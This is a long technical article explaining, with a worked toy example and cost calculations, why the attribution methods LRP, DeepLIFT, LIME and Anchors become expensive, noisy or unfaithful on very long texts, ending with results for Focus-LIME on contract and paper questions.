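# Why LRP, DeepLIFT, LIME and Anchors struggle to explain predictions on very long texts

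## What the four methods do, shown on one short sentence

Attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by identifying the parts of the input that produced it. If a classifier labels a film review positive, an attribution method picks out the words that led to the label. Four of the best-known methods are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), DeepLIFT, LIME and Anchors, published between 2015 and 2018. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of the field, calls their explanations local because each one explains the prediction for a single input, not the model as a whole.

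The papers that introduced the four methods tested them on photographs, handwritten digits, DNA sequences, tables and fairly short texts. People now give language models whole contracts and case files, and all four methods struggle on inputs that long. The problems start at a different step in each method, so it helps to see the steps first on a text short enough to check by hand.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The target is the number that the explanation has to account for, such as a classifier's score or probability for a class. For a model that writes text, the target is usually the log-probability of the answer. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a recent attribution method for language models, calculates this by adding up the log-probabilities of the answer tokens, each given the prompt and the answer so far. An attribution score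 is a number for how much one piece of the input contributed to the target. The score is positive if the piece supported the target and negative if it opposed it.

### One review, four explanations

This example uses an invented review, "Slow start but the ending is not bad", and an invented classifier that calls a review positive when its score is above zero. "Slow" lowers the score by 1 and "bad" lowers it by 2. One hidden neuron handles negation. It adds 1 for "not" and 1 for "bad", subtracts a constant 1 (called a bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. It therefore outputs 1 only when both words are present, and this output adds 4 to the score. The other five words don't affect the score. The review scores −1 − 2 + 4 = 1, which is positive. Real models have billions of weights and this one has only a handful, but the four methods follow the same procedures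 on both.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. It makes perturbed copies of the review by deleting words at random, runs each copy through the classifier, and fits a surrogate model, a linear formula with one weight per word, to the results. The fit minimises the squared error between formula and classifier, and copies closer to the original count for more. A cap on the number of words with non-zero weights keeps the explanation short. Eight words allow only 2⁸ = 256 different copies, so a computer can try them all. If all 256 count equally, the best fit gives "not" a weight of +2, "slow" −1 and "bad" 0. "Bad" gets 0 because it lowers the score by 2 in copies without "not" and raises it by 2 in copies with it, and its single weight averages the two effects. If only the original and the copies with one missing word count, the weights are +4 for "not",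 +2 for "bad" and −1 for "slow". The user chooses how fast a copy's influence falls with its distance from the original, and this choice can change the explanation.

Two years after publishing LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) addressed this weakness in *Anchors*. A reader who learns from LIME that "not" is positive in one sentence may wrongly assume the same of "not good". *Anchors* therefore looks for a rule instead of weights. An anchor is a small set of words that, if kept, almost always preserves the prediction whatever happens to the rest (in at least 95% of altered copies in their experiments). For text, the method makes these copies by swapping some of the other words for words of the same part of speech, preferring similar ones. Swapping words instead of deleting them keeps the copies readable and equally long.

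The search starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the word that most raises the rule's precision, the share of copies whose prediction is unchanged. Suppose the sampler leaves each free word unchanged half the time. With no word fixed, a quarter of the copies keep both "not" and "bad", and only those stay positive, so the precision is a quarter. Fixing "not" raises it to a half, and fixing "bad" as well raises it to 1, so the search stops there. Ribeiro and colleagues also define a rule's coverage, the share of all copies to which it applies, which is a quarter here. Among rules that are precise enough, they prefer the one with the widest coverage.

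LRP is the oldest of the four. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, devised it for image classifiers, and *What is relevant in a text document?* carried it over to text. It treats the score as a quantity, relevance, and passes it backward through the network layer by layer. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed on the way forward, so the total stays constant. In the form that Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, use for linear layers, input *i* receives from neuron *j* the share

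Rᵢ = (zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ,

where zᵢwᵢⱼ is the contribution of the input and zⱼ the sum of all contributions including the bias. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The review's score of 1 splits into −1 for "slow", −2 for "bad" and +4 for the hidden neuron. That neuron had received 1 from "not", 1 from "bad" and −1 from its bias, so its 4 units go back as 4, 4 and −4. "Not" ends with 4, "bad" with −2 + 4 = 2 and "slow" with −1. The words alone add up to 5, and the missing −4 sits with the bias. As Arras and colleagues note, the tokens' relevances add up exactly to the score only if every bias in the model is zero.

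DeepLIFT, described by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, also works backward. The user chooses a neutral reference input, such as a black image or a row of padding tokens. The method then takes the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for the reference, and divides that difference among the input's parts. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) write that LRP explains the score itself, while DeepLIFT explains the score minus the reference's score.

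The reference is eight blanks, which score 0, so the gap is 1. Between the two runs, the hidden neuron's total rises from −1 to 1, a change of 2, while its output rises from 0 to 1, a change of 1. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the ratio of these changes, ½, as the multiplier for everything that passes through the neuron, so "not" and "bad" each get ½ × 4 = 2 from it. The final scores are 2 for "not", −2 + 2 = 0 for "bad" and −1 for "slow". They add up to the gap exactly, which Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta. The bias gets no score because it is the same in both runs.

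| | LIME, all copies equal | LIME, nearest copies only | LRP | DeepLIFT | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | +2 | +4 | +4 | +2 | in the rule |
| "bad" | 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | in the rule |
| "slow" | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | – |
| other five words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| constant or bias | −1 | −4 | −4 | 0 | – |
| sum (true score: 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |

Every method identifies "not" as important, but they disagree about "bad" because they don't all measure the same thing, even though each does its arithmetic correctly. LRP and the narrow version of LIME describe how small changes would affect the review as it stands. The wide version of LIME includes copies of the review that are missing half the words on average, and DeepLIFT compares the review with a text that has none of its words. The columns match this neatly only because the classifier is so simple. On a real network, they could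 all differ.

A more practical difference is how much access to the model each method needs. LIME and Anchors only send in altered texts and record the outputs, so they can be used through a company's paid interface, provided that it returns a label or, for LIME, preferably a probability. LRP and DeepLIFT need the model's weights and the activation of every neuron, so outsiders cannot use them on a closed model. However, they need only one backward pass through the network, after one ordinary run for LRP and two for DeepLIFT, whereas LIME and Anchors need a run for each altered text.

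### Judging an explanation

Anyone can look up what a toy classifier did, but nobody can do this with a real one, and an explanation that looks right may be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers had often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, which researchers usually measure by comparing the explanation with the words people mark as evidence.

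An explanation can be faithful to the model but implausible to people, or the reverse. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that told newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and the words it picked out included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". No human annotator would mark those. Yet "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of these belonged to the atheism class, so the word was useful for predicting the class. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the opposite case, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds sensible but has little to do with how the model made it.

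The usual check on faithfulness is the deletion test, which removes the highest-scored pieces of the input and measures how far the target falls. Deleting "not" from the review takes the score from 1 to −3, so an explanation that ranks "not" first does well. An early version for images, in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), replaced small squares of pixels with random values and summarized the drop in the target as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Current work on language models often reports two related measures, RISE and MAS, for which lower is better.

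Evidence recovery tests whether a method finds evidence that the experimenter already knows, often because the experimenter planted it. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure it as the share of known key tokens among the top-scored 10% of input tokens. If the known evidence in the review is "not bad" and the budget is two words, LRP recovers both. DeepLIFT is certain to recover only "not", because "bad" is tied at zero with the five idle words. Both tests are proxies for faithfulness, which nobody can observe directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a recent thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since the results of such proxies can vary from task to task and model to model.

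### What counts as long, and what grows

When these methods were new to text, a long input was about a page. BERT, the Google model behind many text classifiers around 2019, could process at most 512 tokens at a time. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a limit of 922,000 input tokens for that model, about 1,800 times as many. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of 1 million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. At that rate, BERT's limit was about a page and a quarter, and a million tokens is about 2,500 pages.

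Longer texts have more features, the pieces that need a score. Eight words have 256 possible perturbed copies. For 512 tokens, the number of copies has 155 digits, so a computer can run only a tiny fraction of them. Each run also takes more computation. In the standard design of language models, attention (the operation that lets tokens use information from one another) compares tokens in pairs, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length. A document ten times as long needs a hundred times as much of it.

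Long texts also repeat themselves, which causes problems for tests that remove one input at a time. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output reaches its maximum as soon as either of two inputs is on. When both are on, switching off one changes nothing, so such a test scores both as unimportant. An eight-word review gives its verdict once, but a contract may give the termination date in a dozen places, and deleting any single mention doesn't change the model's answer.

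The output can be long too. A sentiment label is a single target to explain, but a language model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra can produce 128,000 tokens in all. Most attribution methods explain one output token at a time. Pan and colleagues put the computation needed to explain a span of M tokens in a context of N tokens at M × N, so it grows with the length of both the span and the context.

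The last problem is that readers struggle to understand an explanation that involves many features, and faster computers don't help with that. Ribeiro and colleagues recognized this in 2016, when they limited LIME's explanations to a handful of words. They wrote that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, nobody can expect users to understand the reasons for it, even if they can inspect every weight.

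## What one explanation of a long document costs

The compute needed for an explanation is the number of times the model has to run multiplied by the compute each run takes. A longer document increases the compute per run and, for some methods, the number of runs.

### The arithmetic

In a run, every token passes through all the model's weights, and each weight takes one multiplication and one addition. A model with P parameters therefore needs about 2PN operations for N tokens, which grows in step with the length. Attention's pairwise comparisons come on top. If each token uses information only from the tokens before it, a model with L layers and d numbers to represent each token needs about 2LdN² operations for them, so that

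cost of one run ≈ 2PN + 2LdN².

A model with 8 billion parameters commonly has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. For a document of 20,000 tokens, or about 50 pages, multiplying by the parameters takes 320 trillion operations and attention takes another 105 trillion. A GPU that performs 200 trillion operations per second needs 2.1 seconds for both. The two parts take equal computation at about 61,000 tokens, and attention takes more in longer documents.

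LIME's software library makes 5,000 perturbed copies by default, whatever the length of the text. If LIME deletes half the words on average, the copies have about 10,000 tokens each and 50 million in total. The computation that grows linearly with length takes about 67 minutes and attention adds another 11, so explaining one prediction takes 78 minutes of GPU time. Deleting each token in turn, the simplest perturbation test, takes 20,000 runs and almost 12 hours. Anchors has no fixed number of runs, because the number of copies it tests is set during the search.

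LRP takes far less time. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) adapted LRP to attention in *AttnLRP*, and they count two forward passes and one backward pass per explanation when memory is tight. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so one explanation takes about as long as four forward passes, or 8.5 seconds. The table applies the same arithmetic to three lengths, assuming sufficient memory.

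| | 512 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| one run | 0.04 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 23 minutes |
| attention's share of a run | 1% | 25% | 94% |
| LRP (about four runs) | 0.2 seconds | 8.5 seconds | 1.5 hours |
| LIME (5,000 half-length copies) | 1.7 minutes | 78 minutes | 21 days |
| deleting each token in turn | 21 seconds | 12 hours | 44 years |

The bottom row grows fastest because length raises both the number of runs and the computation each run needs. For very long texts, the total computation grows with the cube of the length. The copies don't depend on one another, so a hundred GPUs could finish LIME's 78 minutes of work in under a minute, but the total GPU time would be the same. All these times are for a single target. A long answer multiplies them, to more than 10 hours in one case Pan and colleagues describe.

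### Why caching saves little

Software for language models usually caches, or stores for reuse, the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. If a hundred questions follow the same contract, the model processes the contract only once. Perturbed copies seem well suited to caching because they all come from one document.

However, each token's internal state depends on every token before it. If LIME deletes the third word, it can reuse only the results for the first two words, because the old results for later tokens still contain information from the deleted word. With half the words missing at random, the first gap usually comes within the first few words, which leaves almost nothing to reuse. By default, LIME also deletes every occurrence of a chosen word, so deleting a common word leaves gaps from the first sentences onward.

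Caching helps more with the test that deletes one token at a time. On average, the deleted token is in the middle of the document, so half of the computation that grows in proportion to length can be reused. Only a third of the attention computation can be, because later tokens attend to more text. At 20,000 tokens, caching cuts the time from 12 hours to 6.4. It saves nothing with models such as BERT, where each token's state also depends on the text after it, so a deletion anywhere changes every state.

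### Memory

LIME and Anchors only run the model forward, so the GPU can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. LRP and DeepLIFT need those activations again for the backward pass, so the program must either store or recompute them. DeepLIFT needs two sets, one for the document and one for the reference input.

The attention maps take the most memory. Each attention head in a layer produces a map with one weight for every pair of tokens, so a text of 20,000 tokens gives 400 million weights per map. With 32 heads per layer and 2 bytes per weight, the maps of one layer take 25.6 GB. In a model with 32 layers, the maps take 819 GB in total, which is more than ten 80 GB GPUs can hold. A document twice as long needs four times as much memory.

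Programmers can avoid storing the maps at all. A GPU has a small, fast memory on the chip and a larger, slower one beside it. Standard attention writes the maps to the slow memory and reads them back several times. *FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a fused kernel, a single GPU program that does all the steps of attention. The kernel loads a small block of tokens into the fast memory, computes that block's part of the map, uses it and throws it away. It recomputes each part during the backward pass.

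With fused attention, the extra memory grows linearly with the text's length instead of quadratically. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports that this uses 10 to 20 times less memory, depending on the length. The backward pass also runs two to four times faster despite the repeated work, because moving data had been the bottleneck. According to *GatedFWA* (2025), fused attention is now the default in software for language models. It still compares every pair of tokens, so the N² term in the formula remains.

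Standard fused kernels compute gradients, which measure how the target responds to small changes, whereas LRP follows its own rules. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues listed custom kernels for these rules as something to investigate. In 2025, Arras and colleagues showed that a slightly modified gradient gives the same relevance. Where attention multiplies two quantities, the AttnLRP rule gives each an equal share of the relevance. Halving the ordinary gradient at that point and multiplying by the input at the end has the same effect. The AttnLRP rule for softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights, needs no change. Since halving only introduces a constant factor, it should be possible to run a standard fused kernel and rescale its results. DeepLIFT is harder to compute this way because its multipliers compare two runs and a standard kernel handles one.

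Fused kernels deal with the maps, but each layer has many other activations, which can still add up to tens of gigabytes for a long document. Recomputation, also called gradient checkpointing, reduces this memory but takes more time. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) explains it with a network of 100 layers that stores the output of only every tenth layer. When the backward pass reaches layer 95, the program starts from the stored output of layer 90 and computes layers 91 to 99 again. Memory then grows with the square root of the number of layers, and the recomputation adds one forward pass.

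Programs for language models more often store every layer's output and recompute the activations inside each layer, one layer at a time. For the 8-billion-parameter model and 20,000 tokens, the stored outputs take about 5 GB. They fit on a single 80 GB GPU along with 16 GB of weights and one layer's activations. Without a fused kernel, however, recomputation wouldn't handle much longer texts, because at about 35,000 tokens one layer's attention maps alone would fill 80 GB.

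Larger models run out of memory on shorter texts. Achtibat and colleagues tested contexts of up to 4,096 tokens on four GPUs with 160 GB of memory in total, and AttnLRP ran out of memory on a 70-billion-parameter model. At 2 bytes per weight, the weights alone take up 140 GB. Perturbation needs no more memory than an ordinary run, but the same study tested KernelSHAP, a close relative of LIME, only on image models because it needed too much computing time on large language models.

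### Splitting the document into windows

Another way to save both time and memory is to split the document into overlapping windows and explain each one separately. The quadratic attention term then depends on the length of a window rather than the whole document, and the total computation grows in proportion to the number of windows.

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) measured how much time splitting the input into overlapping windows saves and how much it reduces faithfulness. HETA combines three signals for each token: how much attention carries from the token to the target, how much the model's prediction changes when the token is masked, and the curvature of the target's response to the token. This curvature can reveal influence where the gradient is zero. On inputs of 2,048 tokens, the full method took 1,230 seconds per 1,000 examples.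 With windows of 512 tokens that overlapped by half, it took 690 seconds, and AOPC, the deletion-test score for which higher is better, fell from 0.58 to 0.54. The results varied by up to 0.04 between repeated runs, so this drop alone would prove little. But the drop was the same size in a second test, on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, where AOPC fell from 0.60 to 0.56 with half as much variation. Using a less computationally demanding approximation of the curvature inside the windows recovered part of the loss and saved a little more time.

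The absolute times are hard to reconcile with the published algorithm. By the formula above, GPT-J needs about 0.12 seconds for 2,048 tokens, so the 1.28 seconds per example in the second test would allow about ten runs, but masking every token in turn takes over 2,000. The ratio between the two versions' times is more believable. Seven windows cover the text, and masking every token in each window takes 44% of the full method's token computations, which is fairly close to the measured 56% of its time. At 20,000 tokens, the same calculation gives about 5%, so windows save much more on longer documents.

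Splitting a text into windows also loses more information when the text is long. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example about a method that tests each passage alone, but it applies equally to windows. A model has to say whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One passage states that Alice is taller than Bob, and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. If no window contains both passages, the model never has much reason to answer "Alice". Masking either statement then barely changes the probability of that answer, so both get low scores even though the answer depends on them.

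With 512-token windows that start every 256 tokens, two statements always share a window if they are at most 256 tokens apart, and never do if they are 512 or more apart. Two statements placed at random in a 2,048-token text share a window about a third of the time, compared with about 4% in a 20,000-token text. HETA's modest loss at 2,048 tokens is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on a 50-page contract. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that windowing may miss interactions that span several windows, but call these rare. They are probably not rare in contracts, which often define a term on one page and use it many pages later.

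### Models behind an interface

These calculations assume that users can run the model themselves. On a closed model, LIME and Anchors still work, but LRP, DeepLIFT and HETA don't. The user also pays for every token. At, say, $2 per million input tokens, LIME's 50 million tokens would cost $100 for one explanation.

Many interfaces also return text without probabilities, but LIME's library expects a probability for each class. For generated answers, the perturbation methods that Wang and colleagues describe need the probability that the model would give the original answer after each change to the context. A user can estimate the probability of a short label by sending the same copy many times and counting the answers. With 100 answers per copy, the typical error is about five percentage points when the true probability is near a half. At that rate, 5,000 copies require 500,000 answers. Because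 the repeated prompts are identical, caching can reduce the cost if the company passes on the saving. Counting fails for long answers because the model seldom writes the same text twice.

LIME can also use bare labels, coded as 1 and 0, but each copy then gives less information. If every copy gets the same label, as may happen when a document repeats its point many times, the surrogate model has no variation to fit. Anchors doesn't need probabilities. Some users may prefer to run LRP on an open model that gives the same answer as the closed one, but the scores would describe how the open model reached that answer, and the closed model may have relied on different passages.

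## LIME: too many words for the number of samples

LIME uses 5,000 perturbed copies of a document by default. For a 50-page contract, processing them takes more than an hour of GPU time, and 5,000 may still be too few because a longer document has more words to score and its copies resemble it less.

### From a contract to ten words

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the LIME library's procedure and analyse it mathematically. LIME first lists the distinct words of the text. A word that occurs forty times counts once, so a contract of 15,000 words might have about 1,200 features. To make each altered copy of the contract, LIME draws a number between 1 and 1,200, with every number equally likely. It then picks that many words from the list at random and deletes every occurrence of them. The model returns a probability for each copy.

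To weight the copies by their closeness to the original, LIME writes each one as a row of ones and zeros, one per distinct word, and measures the angle between this row and the original's row of ones. If a copy lacks a share t of the words, the resulting cosine distance is 1 − √(1 − t), and the copy's weight is

weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²).

The bandwidth ν controls how fast the weight falls with distance. LIME's source code sets it to the equivalent of 0.25. A copy missing a tenth of the words then has a weight of 0.98, one missing half has 0.50, and one missing three quarters has 0.14.

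The last step fits the linear formula by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients (the words' weights in the formula). The penalty pulls the coefficients toward zero but rarely makes any exactly zero. By default, LIME then reports the ten words with the largest coefficients, positive or negative, even if none of them matters.

LIME works well on short texts. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that if a model only checks whether a certain word is present, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and all others 0, given enough copies. They also ran LIME 100 times on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, using a small decision tree as the model, and the coefficients stayed close to the values they had calculated. With 5,000 copies and 35 words, there are more than a hundred copies per coefficient.

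The number of copies their guarantee requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so a text with twice as many distinct words needs 512 times as many copies. This requirement is far stricter than necessary. The ninth power of 35 is about 79 trillion, but 5,000 copies were enough for the review. A better estimate for long documents has to be based on the noise in the regression.

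### Copies that are no longer close

The L in LIME stands for "local", because the linear formula only has to approximate the model on texts similar to the original. In a review with eight distinct words, an eighth of the 5,000 copies, or about 625, lack just one word. In the contract with 1,200 distinct words, only about four copies lack just one word, and about 21 lack five or fewer.

The weights don't correct for this, because those 21 copies carry less than 1% of the total weight. Copies that lack more than a quarter of the distinct words (over 300) carry 52%. The coefficients therefore mostly describe how a word affects the model's answer in contracts missing hundreds of words, and the model may handle an intact contract quite differently.

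A smaller bandwidth would favour the close copies, but changing the bandwidth can reverse a coefficient's sign. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in one text and found it negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In a long document, a bandwidth narrow enough to favour close copies also leaves hardly any copies to fit, so in the contract 21 copies would have to determine 1,200 coefficients.

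### How noisy the coefficients are

The noise is easiest to calculate if LIME deletes each word independently with a probability of one half. Let K be the number of copies, n the number of distinct words, and σ the scatter, which is the typical variation in the model's probability that the linear formula doesn't capture. Much of the scatter comes from words that act together, like "not" and "bad" in the film review.

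Take one word first. About K/2 copies contain it and K/2 don't. The average over K/2 copies has a variance of 2σ²/K, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 4σ²/K. But the other words also come and go, and the regression has to estimate their coefficients from the same copies. Each of these uses up roughly one copy's worth of information, which gives

variance of one coefficient ≈ 4σ² / (K − n).

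The variance grows without limit as n approaches K. Once n exceeds K, the regression has more unknowns than equations, and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the model's results exactly.

Suppose the scatter for the contract is 10 percentage points. The table shows the typical error in a coefficient, and how large the tenth-largest coefficient would be if none of the 1,200 words had any effect. A word's real effect has to be larger than this second figure for the word to appear reliably on LIME's list.

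| copies | typical error of a coefficient | tenth-largest coefficient from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 5,000 | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |
| 2,000 | 0.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 1,500 | 1.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 1,250 | 2.8 points | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | no unique fit | no unique fit |

A word that raises the probability by 2 points easily makes the list with 5,000 copies. With 2,000 it has an even chance, and with 1,500 noise usually keeps it off. So the default of 5,000 is adequate for this contract if the scatter is really 10 points and the important words have effects of a few points each. But a million-token collection of filings can easily have more than 5,000 distinct words, and then the default gives no unique fit.

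LIME's actual procedure is noisier than this simplified version. The number of deletions varies so much from copy to copy that words tend to disappear together, which makes their effects harder to separate. The unequal weights also mean that some copies contribute little to the estimate. If the copies far outnumber the words, the 4 in the formula becomes about 8, and the typical error grows by about 40%.

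Ridge regression still returns coefficients when there are more words (n) than samples (K). Among the many sets of coefficients that fit, its penalty favours small ones, which spreads the credit over words that happened to be missing from the same copies. A single word that decides the prediction would still get the largest coefficient, but words with moderate effects would be hard to distinguish from noise.

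Deleting only a few words per copy would keep the copies close to the original but make the noise worse. If every copy of the contract lacked five words, each word would be missing from only about 21 of the 5,000 copies. The 4 in the formula would become about 241, so the variance would be 60 times as large for the same scatter. The scatter would be smaller because the copies would be much more alike, but the effect of any one deletion might be smaller too.

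Some newer software makes far fewer copies. Interpreto, a library for explaining language models, makes 100 by default and scores whole words. By the formula above, 100 copies are too few for a unique fit on a text with more than 100 distinct words, about as many as in one long paragraph. Another library, ferret, makes at most 5,000 by default.

### When only a few words matter

Fewer samples can be enough if most words have no effect. Statisticians have shown that when only s of n features matter, a sparse regression can find them with on the order of s · log n samples. The usual method is LASSO, which penalises the absolute values of the coefficients instead of their squares and sets most of them to exactly zero. If ten words matter out of 1,200, s · log n is about 71. If each of the contract's 15,000 word positions is a separate feature, it is about 96. The number of samples required is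 a multiple of this that depends on the noise, but even ten times as many would be under 1,000 copies. ContextCite, a later method that scores sentences, relies on the same idea.

The original LIME procedure selected words with LASSO (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021, *S-LIME*), but the library no longer does so by default. According to LIME's documentation, when the user asks for more than six words (the default is ten), the library fits all the words and picks those with the largest coefficients. This step uses ridge regression, so it needs enough copies for all the words. LASSO is still available as an option and is probably the better choice for a long document.

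Zhou and colleagues point out that LASSO is known to select false features early, and random sampling makes the selection even less stable. The bound also assumes that the effects of the few important words simply add up, which often isn't true in a long document.

### Evidence that appears more than once

Suppose a model predicts whether Illinois law governs a contract, and any one of five different words is enough for it to predict yes. LIME makes copies of the contract with half the words deleted at random. Removing one of the five words changes the prediction only when the other four are already gone, which happens in one of 16 copies. Each word therefore gets a coefficient of about 6 percentage points, although any of them alone could raise the probability from 0 to 100%. With ten such words, the other nine are all missing in one of 512 copies, and the coefficient falls to 0.2 points.

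With LIME's default deletions and weights, each clue's coefficient is about 5 points when a contract contains five clues that support the answer, and 0.7 points when it contains ten. The table shows that with 5,000 copies, noise alone produces coefficients larger than 0.7 points. LIME is therefore less likely to find any of the supporting clues when a contract contains more of them.

The coefficients also shrink in the opposite case, where the model predicts yes only if all five words are present. With half the words missing, each of the five affects the prediction only in the 1 in 16 copies that contain the other four. A legal clause can combine both problems, since the prediction may depend on several of its words together and the same information may also appear elsewhere in the text.

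Deleting all occurrences of a word together helps if the clues are all the same word. If "Illinois" is the only clue and appears in all five places, one deletion removes all five, and LIME can measure the word's full effect. But LIME then cannot show a reader which occurrence the model used. "Illinois" may appear in the governing-law clause, in one company's address and in a list of offices. All three get the same coefficient, and LIME's display code highlights them in the same shade.

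Common words cause a related problem because LIME deletes every occurrence of a word at once. Deleting "not" reverses every prohibition in the contract, and deleting "the" damages nearly every sentence. Each word's coefficient therefore combines the effects of hundreds of changes in unrelated clauses, and some of those effects may cancel out.

Users can turn the merging off, so that LIME scores each position separately. LIME's documentation recommends this only for classifiers that use word order, which all modern language models do. The contract then has 15,000 features, three times the default number of copies. Getting the typical error back to 0.3 points would take 18,800 copies. In this mode, LIME also replaces words with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting them, so the copies no longer get shorter. Running the 18,800 copies through the 8-billion-parameter model would take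 about 11 hours of GPU time, even if the placeholders took up no more tokens than the words they replaced.

The documentation of ELI5, another explanation library with its own version of LIME, describes the same trade-off. If all occurrences of a word are merged, the explanation may miss that the word matters at the start of a document but not at the end. Treating each position separately solves this, but the explanation can be noisier and need more samples.

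### Different runs, different explanations

In 2021, before long-context language models became common, Zhou and colleagues measured this noise by running LIME repeatedly on the same predictions with the same settings. Their hardest case was a neural network that predicted sepsis from hospital records, with 25 measurements for each of 24 hours, or 600 features. They made 1,000 perturbed copies per run and compared the features selected in 20 runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either.

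For the top five features, the average index was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. An index of 0.18 means that two lists of five typically share only one or two features. On a cancer dataset with 30 features, the index for the top five was 0.59, also using 1,000 copies.

Their alternative, S-LIME, chooses the number of copies as it runs. Before it adds a feature to the list, it tests whether that feature's lead over the runner-up would probably hold in a fresh sample. If not, it makes more copies and starts again. If the lead is half as large as the test requires, S-LIME needs four times as many copies. When two features have nearly the same effect, no practical number of copies is enough to establish their order, so the user sets a maximum. With a maximum of 100,000 copies, the index for the top five rose to 1.0 for the first patient and 0.78 for the second.

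These were medical measurements, so the numbers don't transfer directly to words. The stable lists could also be wrong. With more copies, LIME converges on the best linear formula for its perturbed data, but Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear formula with a few features may not suit such a network.

In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) used LIME to explain predictions by BERT and two related models, with between 1,000 and 7,000 altered copies of each text. They compared the results with the explanations from the default 5,000 copies. For film reviews from IMDB, the explanations were on average 71.5% similar to the default ones. For two other collections, they were 82% and 84% similar, and Burger and colleagues found that explanations of longer documents were less stable. Below 4,000 copies, even slight changes in the number produced very different explanations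 of the film reviews.

Burger and colleagues left the cause open, but the variance formula suggests one. For a review with 150 distinct words, using 1,000 copies instead of 5,000 makes the typical error 2.4 times as large. Many words in a review have similar small effects, so a little noise can change their order. Burger and colleagues also caution that an earlier study that used 500 copies overstated how unstable LIME is.

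They then looked for small edits that would change an explanation without changing the prediction. In one example, a model diagnosed peptic ulcers from a patient's description of symptoms. Replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved the word "joint" (in "joint pain") from third place in the explanation to eleventh, but the diagnosis stayed the same.

### Narrowing the search: Focus-LIME

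*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method, reduces the number of words instead of increasing the number of copies. The researchers use the example of a 6,000-word contract and a question about which state's or country's law applies. They argue that plain LIME spreads its samples over thousands of irrelevant words, so noise hides the few important ones. They call this attribution dilution.

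Focus-LIME works in two phases. In the first, it uses a smaller, cheaper model, called a proxy, to find the relevant part of the document. It splits the document into paragraphs, scores them by applying LIME to the proxy, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It then splits these into sentences and repeats the process until the remaining text is short enough. In the second phase, it sends copies of the document to the target model, which is the model the user wants to explain. Each copy keeps all the text outside the selected region, while each word inside the region has a 50% chance of being kept. A weighted linear regression then gives the scores for the words in the region.

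Removing words only from the selected region reduces the noise and keeps the copies close to the original. If the region has 150 words, 1,000 copies give a typical error of 0.7 points when the scatter is 10. With the same number of copies, a model with 6,000 separate word positions would have no unique fit. The copies stay close to the original because even one missing half of the region still contains about 99% of the contract.

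Liu and colleagues tested the method on yes/no questions about legal contracts (from the CUAD dataset) and scientific papers (from Qasper). The target models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, both from 2024. They compared the method with plain LIME, using 1,000 copies, and with the proxy's explanation alone, using 10,000 copies because the proxy is cheaper to run. Their AOPC score is the average fall in the probability of the original answer as they delete the top one, two and so on up to 100 words.

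| AOPC (higher is better) | contracts, GPT-4o | contracts, DeepSeek V3 | papers, GPT-4o | papers, DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain LIME, 1,000 copies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| proxy only, 10,000 copies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Focus-LIME with a proxy | 0.481 | 0.524 | 0.287 | 0.287 |
| Focus-LIME without a proxy | 0.489 | 0.535 | 0.291 | 0.273 |

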